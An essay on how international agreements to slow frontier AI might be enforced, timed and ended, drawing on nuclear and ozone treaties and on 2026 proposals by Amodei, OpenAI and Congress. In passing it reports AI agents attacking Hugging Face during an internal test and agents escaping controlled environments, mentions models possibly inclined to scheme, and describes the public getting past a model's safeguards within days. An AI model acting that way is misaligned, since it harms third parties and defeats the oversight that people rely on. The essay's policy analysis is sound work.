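An agreement can also fail even if all the monitoring equipment works. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that praises the plan as the best blueprint so far, calls conduct the plan's weakest link. Its author writes in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* that evidence can appear "and the people in charge can still explain it away".

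The critic who wants to dismantle the chip factories imagines an Indian company publishing an incomplete description of a new training method, which its lenient regulator approves. American academics notice that the company's model seems smarter, although its test scores have hardly changed. They write to the American safety institute, which has 200 staff and is already dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time officials talk to India, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the method. A month later, one technique suggests that the new models may be more inclined to scheme. The American president, in the middle of a separate crisis, would then have to threaten other countries over a technical score that few people understand.

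Nobody in the story conceals anything important for long, and no official is especially foolish. The critic thinks such delays would prevent governments from slowing algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and trusts governments more to control physical things such as chips and factories. This further supports Davidson's limits on hardware, because if officials failed to restrain software, they would at least not have supplied it with 10,000 times as much compute.

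Under Plan A, trustworthy AI advisers are meant to help voters and politicians make better decisions, and open research is meant to let outsiders expose bad ones. These could help leaders who lack information, but a leader with a political reason to ignore the evidence could ignore the advisers too. The plan's rule for dangerous research is also vague. In a passage quoted in the *short summary*, countries that dislike what somebody is doing will "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". A rule set in advance, with a stated test and an automatic response, would leave officials less room to dismiss the evidence, though somebody would still have to write the test.

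## How long limits should last and what should end them

An agreement also needs an exit condition, a stated test that relaxes or ends the limits once it is met. Most advocates of a slowdown want it to end one day, but few have said what would end it. Suppose two countries agree to limit training until AI is "safe" but don't define the word. If safety research goes slowly, the country losing more money will start to argue that AI is already safe enough, and the agreement may lapse with the research half done. If the research goes well, the country that benefits from the limits can always ask for one more study, and people could lose the benefits of stronger AI for good even though nobody chose a permanent ban. An exit condition could prevent both outcomes if the countries agree on it early enough.

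### Four reasons not to wait too long

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives four reasons not to slow down too much. He thinks the biggest risk is that the agreement falls apart. A member of the Plan A team used an estimate of about a 50% chance of this within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, an agreement would have about a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 3% chance of lasting 50. But a likely collapse is mainly a reason to do the most important safety work early. It justifies an early restart only if a planned restart would be safer than a collapse.

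His second reason is hidden compute. A country might secretly keep 1.5% of its own chips, and the legal projects should finish their work before it can use them to reach an intelligence explosion. The Plan A team's rough guess is that the country would need more than a decade. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". If the country could hide 5% of its chips, roughly the share that Koopmanschap and Barten think would go untraced worldwide, its project would have more than three times the compute and need less time. This is a better argument against a complete freeze than against a slow advance, because every year of secret work adds to the country's lead if legal models stand still, while it has to keep up with them if they improve.

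Better chips and algorithms would make an agreement harder to enforce even if nobody had hidden a chip when it began. A model that needs a city-sized data centre today might one day need only equipment that a university could afford, which anybody could hide. Alexander expects this to become pressing within a few decades and wants to finish before then, but it could happen much sooner. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips now will take a single chip in a little over eight years, or about 17 years if regulation halves the pace.

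The trend may flatten before then, since nobody knows how little compute a dangerous model could need. Ordinary computers are also a poor substitute for AI chips. In a follow-up, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander explains that hundreds of consumer chips would struggle to match one H100 because their connections are slow and their memory is limited. The trend is still his strongest reason, because trust between the two governments would not remove the problem. He thinks stopping it completely could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

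The fourth reason is that AI could reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and "mirror life", meaning artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. As a delay goes on, the risk from AI falls but these other risks add up, until waiting does more harm than good. Alexander thinks this allows a slightly longer delay than his other reasons do, but still only decades.

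Dangers other than AI are probably the weakest reason to restart development. By Bostrom's waiting rule, if those dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, they would justify a restart only once safety research had become very slow. Stronger AI could also make an engineered pandemic more likely, and the permitted models could already help prevent one.

Alexander concludes that people should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two. His reasons don't show that AI will be safe by then, and he says the Plan A team would recommend going slower if its calculations changed.

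### How START, New START and the Iran deal ended

Alexander's main precedents are nuclear agreements. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, had a term of 15 years. The parties had to meet at least a year before it expired to consider an extension, and they could extend it repeatedly, by five years each time. Either could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

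Neither side withdrew from START, although the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing it. The treaty lasted until 2009, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The two governments let it expire, and its successor, New START, took effect only in February 2011. For more than a year, neither side could inspect the other's weapons under either treaty.

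New START was easier to leave and harder to extend. Article XIV of the *New START Treaty* set a term of ten years, allowed a single extension of up to five years, and let either country withdraw on three months' notice. Both countries made the required cuts by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). They agreed on the extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired.

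The pandemic had already halted inspections when Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records. Article XIV of the treaty covers withdrawal but not suspension, so Russia escaped inspections without formally leaving. Both governments said they would still keep to the numerical limits, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads in 2024, and without inspections the United States could not be sure.

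In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a better one. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November but promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. By December there were still no negotiations, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

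New START's limits ended because the treaty had used up its one extension and keeping them required a new agreement, not because anyone had judged the world safe enough to do without them. An expiry date can push two governments to negotiate, but only if both would dislike the result of doing nothing.

The Iran deal of 2015 used the opposite default for its main penalty. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If a party formally complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. This power to restore sanctions, known as snapback, was set to expire on 18 October 2025.

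The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, shortly before they would have lost the power to do so. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief (Mishra, 2025). A proposal to extend the deal by six months also got four votes, according to the United Nations. But China, Iran and Russia called the European move "legally and procedurally flawed" and said the Council's role had ended on 18 October, according to the Arms Control Association.

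The two sides therefore could not agree on whether the sanctions were back. The automatic rule prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it did not establish who was entitled to invoke the rule. Its expiry date also gave the Europeans a reason to act just before the deadline, when they might otherwise have kept talking.

Temporary limits can also become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That made sense because most of them had never wanted the nuclear weapons it forbade. A similar extension of an AI agreement would require its members to give up advanced AI that many of them do want.

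### What Finke recommends

Treaties rarely define what would count as success. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none had a specific test for ending the agreement altogether. Most instead have terms for a member that wants to leave early. Finke imagines that China and the NATO countries have capped the compute used to train a model, and considers when they should raise the cap.

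Finke wants an exit condition to have four properties, listed here from most to least important:

1. Accuracy: the condition is met only if the risk has really fallen, even when companies try to game it.
2. Sovereignty: governments keep enough freedom that they would rather stay in the agreement than break it.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

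Accuracy and verifiability usually conflict. Anyone can check a date, but a date reveals nothing about safety. These are Finke's ratings:

| What ends or relaxes the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
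| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

An agreement with no stated condition for ending can still end if every member consents, but any one member can block a restart. Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. It is the most accurate condition for ending limits, but nobody has yet written a reliable test for it.

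One of Finke's examples shows how hard that would be. Developers hired people to try to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. In 3,000 hours of testing, nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. The developers then opened a similar challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. Governments relying on the first test could have relaxed a treaty's limits less than a week before members of the public got past the safeguards.

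The rating for incidents looks too high. Finke warns that a good record with today's models is weak evidence about stronger ones, and that it can be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. An incident record should therefore score low on accuracy and at most medium on verifiability.

Because nobody can write a good test yet, Finke recommends starting the limits now and writing the test later. The agreement would run for five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

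The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the damage to the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke reverses the order because AI advances too fast for governments to finish the research before imposing limits.

A member could also withdraw on four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke includes this option mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed. The notice period is much shorter than the 12 months in MIRI's draft, and a government could secretly prepare before giving notice.

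Five years may be too long for an agreement that caps only training runs. In Gan's main example, cooperation fails after less than 19 months because both countries keep adding chips, so Finke's agreement would probably also need to limit new chips.

### When one side gains more from a restart

Suppose the limits have held for five years and the safety evidence looks good. Country A has four times as many chips as country B, so lifting the limits would probably put A far ahead. Each government then has a reason to judge the evidence by what it stands to gain or lose.

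| What ends the limits | What A can do | What B can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Refuse an extension and build data centres in advance | Leave or cheat before the date | A restart, whatever the evidence |
| An expert vote | Appoint experts who are easily satisfied | Appoint experts who ask for more studies | Deadlock, or a decision that the loser rejects |
| A technical safety test | Train its models to pass | Dispute the result or demand a harder test | A restart if the models pass |
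| A period without incidents | Conceal incidents | Stage one | A decision that depends on who cheats better |

The technical test works best here, because its result depends least on who wants a restart. It would work even better if both governments agreed on it at the beginning, before either knew which would be ahead. But AI will change in five years, and a test written in the first year may miss dangers that exist by the fifth. If the governments rewrite the test, each will push for the version that suits it. Long public trials would at least be harder to game than a fixed list of questions.

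B's real objection is that it would lose the race after a restart, so even a perfect test would not satisfy it. The two governments could reduce that fear by raising the cap on the size of training runs at the same pace for both countries, as in Plan A. A could then use its extra chips for more runs but not for larger ones. Sharing the benefits would also help. Letting B acquire more chips before the restart would help too, though A would give up some of its lead.

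The governments also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on a test. Under Finke's plan the limits end, so A can reject every proposed test and wait. If the limits instead continued until both governments approved a test, B could keep them forever by rejecting every test. A compromise would be to raise the cap by one small step at the deadline, perhaps threefold, and set a date for the next decision. A would then gain only a little by blocking a test, and B could not freeze the cap by refusing to agree.

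## Whether to build the rules in steps or all at once

Finke would start the limits now and write the exit test later, because governments don't yet know what to test for. Regulators have this difficulty with most new technologies. While a technology is young, they can easily redirect it but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, companies have built factories and customers depend on the product, so changing course is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British academic who described it in 1980.

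Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes a dilemma in regulating AI. Premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly could mean living with a high level of risk. Waiting for research to settle the matter would not help much, because he thinks that could easily take decades. Regulating too late is also worse for AI than for most technologies, such as cars, because a rule that arrives after a loss of control is useless.

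### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Three come from bad timing or bad drafting. A pause that comes too early can use up support for a later one. Hasty rules can produce "safety theater", meaning paperwork that slows useful products and takes staff away from the real risks. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders can watch it.

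Three more risks come from gaps in the agreement. Developers may move to less careful countries, members may cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

A campaign for a pause can do damage even if no pause follows. If people warn of a catastrophe and none comes, others are less likely to listen the next time. Talk of how powerful AI will be can intensify the race between countries. AI companies may unite and play down the risk, and a few campaigners may turn to violence, which would make calm policy harder.

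A pause that holds has its own dangers. It could cause a recession in which people fight harder over what is left. It could leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI would have reduced, and enforcing it could make governments more totalitarian. It could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

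Bostrom calls these dangers plausible but doesn't estimate their probabilities, and he grants that even a failed campaign might bring in more money for safety research. The dangers he lists are a better argument against bad rules than against fast ones. Governments that hurry are more likely to mistime a pause or require useless paperwork, but starting with a weak, partial agreement makes it more likely that developers will move abroad and chips will accumulate.

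### What two years of talks would cost

The case for haste rests mostly on how much AI could improve during negotiations. Suppose that the length of the tasks AI systems can do, measured by the time a person would need, doubles every four months. Two years of talks would then span 24 / 4 = 6 doublings, and 2⁶ = 64. If the best systems could do tasks that take a person one working day when the talks opened, they could do tasks that take 64 working days, or about three months, when the talks closed. The table shows how the multiple changes under other assumptions.

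| Length of the talks | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 2 years | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 years | 32,768 | 181 | 32 |

Few trends last long enough for the 32,768 to be taken literally, and a system that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. But the negotiators would still be writing rules for systems that were obsolete before anybody signed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worried that even the policies governments were adopting in 2026 were at least a year out of date. At four months per doubling, the length of tasks AI can do grows eightfold in a year.

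Governments have good reason to begin early, but a detailed treaty that tried to settle everything at once would go out of date as fast as one negotiated slowly. Members would need a way to tighten the rules without negotiating a new treaty each time.

### Four sequences and their precedents

| Sequence | Precedent | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| A framework convention, then protocols with binding limits | Protection of the ozone layer | Convention March 1985, protocol September 1987, in force January 1989 |
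| Commitments triggered by stated capabilities | Promises by 16 AI companies in Seoul | May 2024 |
| A small club that later widens | The Partial Test Ban Treaty on nuclear tests | Signed August 1963, in force October 1963 |
| National law, then a treaty | The American ban on ozone-damaging gases in most spray cans | Ban 1978, convention 1985 |

Two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol then required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed instead to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Members could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered, without asking every country to ratify again. An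 AI agreement could copy that rule for its thresholds.

The timetable is less encouraging. About 30 months passed between the ozone convention and its protocol, and something that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of about 180 in that time. The climate agreements took much longer. Governments adopted the framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and the protocol took effect only in 2005, without the United States.

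Under a triggered commitment, a developer promises in advance to have certain safeguards in place, or stop, if a model can, say, help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody has to agree on when AI will become dangerous. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, compares the early versions to a minimum viable product, the rough first release that a software company improves once people use it. He would judge them less by their rigour than by how often companies revise them and whether those companies settle the questions the early versions left open.

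But a company that can revise its promise can also weaken it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a risky system first. In a treaty, governments could at least require a member to get the others' consent before loosening a commitment. The trigger also needs a reliable test.

A small group of countries can move fastest, but if it leaves the hardest part for later, that part may never get done. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958 and were stuck on inspections. In July 1963 they left underground tests, the part that needed inspectors, out of the ban and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks. More than 100 countries eventually joined, but France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere, and the three founders carried out hundreds more tests underground. A 1996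 treaty that would ban underground tests too has never taken effect.

MIRI also wants the agreement's membership to grow over time. The founders would pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, when there are the most non-members to watch, so that smaller countries could join more cheaply later. MIRI recommends starting with transparency, confidence-building and the development of verification, and establishing commitments gradually. It sets no dates for these phases, although it warns that every delay makes secret projects harder to prevent. A hesitant government could therefore stay in the transparency phase for years while claiming to follow the plan.

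The club would be most vulnerable while it was small, because its cautious members would slow down and reckless outsiders would not. A few researchers who moved abroad could take much of the necessary knowledge with them. MIRI's draft would therefore forbid members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere in the world. Members would also refuse to import AI services from outside the club, so that companies with no safety costs could not undercut members' companies.

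A country can pass its own laws without foreign consent, and its officials can learn which rules work before proposing them to other countries. National laws can also create support for a treaty. Once American manufacturers had lost the spray-can market at home, they had a reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules. But in Gan's simulations, some domestic limits made a global catastrophe more likely when a rival was racing.

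The ozone and test-ban cases together suggest starting with a limit that countries can already check and agreeing from the start how they will tighten it. For AI, that would probably mean first counting the chips in large data centres and later restricting how people use those chips.

### How Amodei's proposals changed

Of the four sequences, governments are furthest along with national law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress by early December 2026. Amodei's proposals show how quickly the right content for such a law can change.

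In 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but he did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He feared that a law written then would impose pointless requirements and miss the main risk. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. It backed such laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026. The disclosures were meant to supply evidence for a more precise law later, which is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma if that law arrives in time.

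By June 2026, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside testers would check every AI model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He accepted that AI might soon look more like nuclear material than an aeroplane, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

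The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Amodei's June proposal would have required OpenAI to report the attack promptly. But it mainly gave the government power over the release of models, and OpenAI had not released anything. If Congress had passed the proposal at once, part of it would have been out of date within weeks.

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for slower progress as well as safer products. He proposed three steps that companies and governments need not take in strict order. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, similar to the government supervisors who work among the staff at some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such coordination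 difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily for now because passing laws takes time.

Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this doesn't commit him to any particular policy. OpenAI had already asked Congress that month for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including independent assessment and tests before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

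### The five principles of November

On 30 November, in Part 2 of the essay, Amodei set out five principles for an American law that would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

1. Risk assessment: companies would assess a new frontier model whenever they started to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
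2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed private firms would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit: a much more capable new model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
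5. Pacing: regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a set level of capability if its safety had not improved to match.

The first two principles close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The fifth depends on capability thresholds, which Amodei prefers to limits on compute. He gives no figures for the thresholds and would let an agency set them. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules.

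Amodei compares the fourth rule, the most original, to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. Even if designing and training a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, each built with the help of the last, and a 60-day wait would allow six. But engineers could design the successor during the wait with the older model's help, so the real delay would be shorter. The rule also doesn't limit how much AI improves with each generation.

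Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason counts only against a pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would notice if he were wrong. Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely matters most for an international agreement, because a verified treaty with China would address the worry about authoritarian states, and the lost benefits have to be weighed against the danger.

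### OpenAI's limits and the employees' letter

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, because they think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model.

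OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress. Perplexity is inexpensive to measure and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and counts words the same way. But developers can train a finished model to act as an agent without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would not cover that, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants other tests.

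Amodei took the title phrase of his September essay from the employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked only for the tools to pace AI.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | Governments, once the tools exist |
| Amodei, 30 November | How soon a model may help build its successors, and models whose safety lags behind their capability | A government agency, under US law |
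| OpenAI, 30 November | How far AI may exceed people | Developers through shared standards, and eventually society |
| Anthropic's own measures | When it trains, releases and uses its new models | Anthropic |

In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, the employees were trying to preserve the ability to control AI while little was known about its effects. Their request is the easiest to accept and would not slow AI development by itself. OpenAI's proposal has the most ambitious aim because it could in principle hold AI at a fixed level for years, as Plan A does. It is also the vaguest about who could make a company stop.

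### The companies' own delays

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Its CEO, Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

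The company is also trying its own waiting period, but for 14 days instead of 60 to 90. Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and says this had a "real competitive cost".

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. Google does not seem to have slowed down, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Voluntary delays have shown that a company can wait for some weeks, but they have not led every rival to do the same. Amodei agrees, and wants the law to require the waiting period.

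### Are the companies writing rules for themselves?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks that rules for companies with large legal teams will let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Neither complaint is very strong. Amodei's law would exempt small companies, and the price of chips already keeps most of them away from the frontier. In June he asked for protection against political favouritism and for the power to block models to be limited to four named dangers. A waiting period would also hurt the leading developer most, because it would delay that developer's new models. It could still suit a leader that feared its rivals' next models more than it valued its own.

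Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, has a better objection because it concerns what Anthropic has done. He likes much of the essay, but he told followers that the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams (2026), that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. A month later, Amodei asked for nearly the opposite. Anthropic helped pass the state transparency laws, but having to disclose information restricts a company much less than a government power to stop its training.

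Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities, so Congress could find out fairly soon. Until then, his proposals are better evidence of what a useful law might contain than of what Anthropic will accept. He published them 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had a reputation for safety and a share price to protect.

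Companies can also weaken the effect of a good law after it passes. Zvi says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it actually uses. He adds that evaluators have not received quite the access that companies promised, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

### Whether pacing is too weak

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks that the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. After the September essay, Häggström compared pacing to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that he was too generous and should have written 85 instead of 50.

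He is right about the 14 days. He assumes, which he admits is optimistic, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days, as in Anthropic's own experiment, come to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months, which is more than four times as long and close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. By this rough measure, the law he proposes could give researchers about as much time as he says they need, though engineers who keep working during the waits would use up some of it.

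A delay helps only if people learn more during it. OpenAI took about eight weeks from first noticing an agent on a message board to realising that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A 60-day wait would have left almost no time to fix the problem. Embedded evaluators might have found out sooner. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that judging models one at a time will fail however long the evaluators have, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do later. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

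Under Amodei's rule, the wait ends on a set day unless an agency extends it. Congress could instead make the wait last until outside evaluators are satisfied. That would address much of what Yoon and Häggström object to, and a slow or confused investigation would then delay the company instead of the public's protection. But if Westover and Sheffield are right about the tests, honest evaluators might never be satisfied, and pacing would become the pause that Amodei rejects.

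## How the argument has been received in Washington

Amodei wrote his November proposals for Congress. A day after he published them, the conservative magazine National Review ran a post, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), that described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Members of both parties accept that advanced AI can be dangerous, but only a small group, mostly progressives, want to slow it down. President Trump, who would have to approve any agreement with China, publicly rejects a slowdown.

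### Whether the danger is real

Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needs is a "high IQ" president, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. His reason, given in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, was that the "very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everybody within 12 years were now predicting that AI would, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. This argument is about who is giving the warning. It gives no reason to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face, and the people worried about AI include the heads of companies that sell it.

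The administration still takes some AI risks seriously. It stalled the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at cyberattacks, and in June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to show the government new models before release. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants the United States to stay ahead while keeping the ability to intervene, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. So the administration objects mainly to predictions of human extinction and to anyone else's claim to control the technology.

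Other Republicans have gone further. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills because AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed making the agents' developers and operators liable for hacking. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, calls recursive self-improvement a danger and wants companies to stop racing towards it.

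Supporters of a ban have answered the charge of a hoax by quoting the companies. The bill's two sponsors recall in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, that OpenAI promised to "halt further development", and Meta to "stop development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate. They complain that no company has taken meaningful steps to keep such promises. The complaint was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused its largest training run that summer, but quoting the companies is a good tactic because a company's own policy is hard to dismiss as the work of climate activists. Some employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path.

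### Whether slowing down would help

President Trump told the UN, "We're going to encourage [AI], not rein it in." He expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Sanders thinks Trump is mainly worried about what slowing AI down would do to the economy.

Many members of Congress want safety rules without a slowdown. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. After an accident, its members would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong and advise Congress.

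The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, takes a similar approach. It would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a company's development, internal use or release of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Officials could use this power only after they had recognised an emergency. They probably couldn't use it against a company because its safety work was falling steadily behind.

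The Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans new training. The university with 1,000 H100s in the earlier example would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. When Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June, a safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

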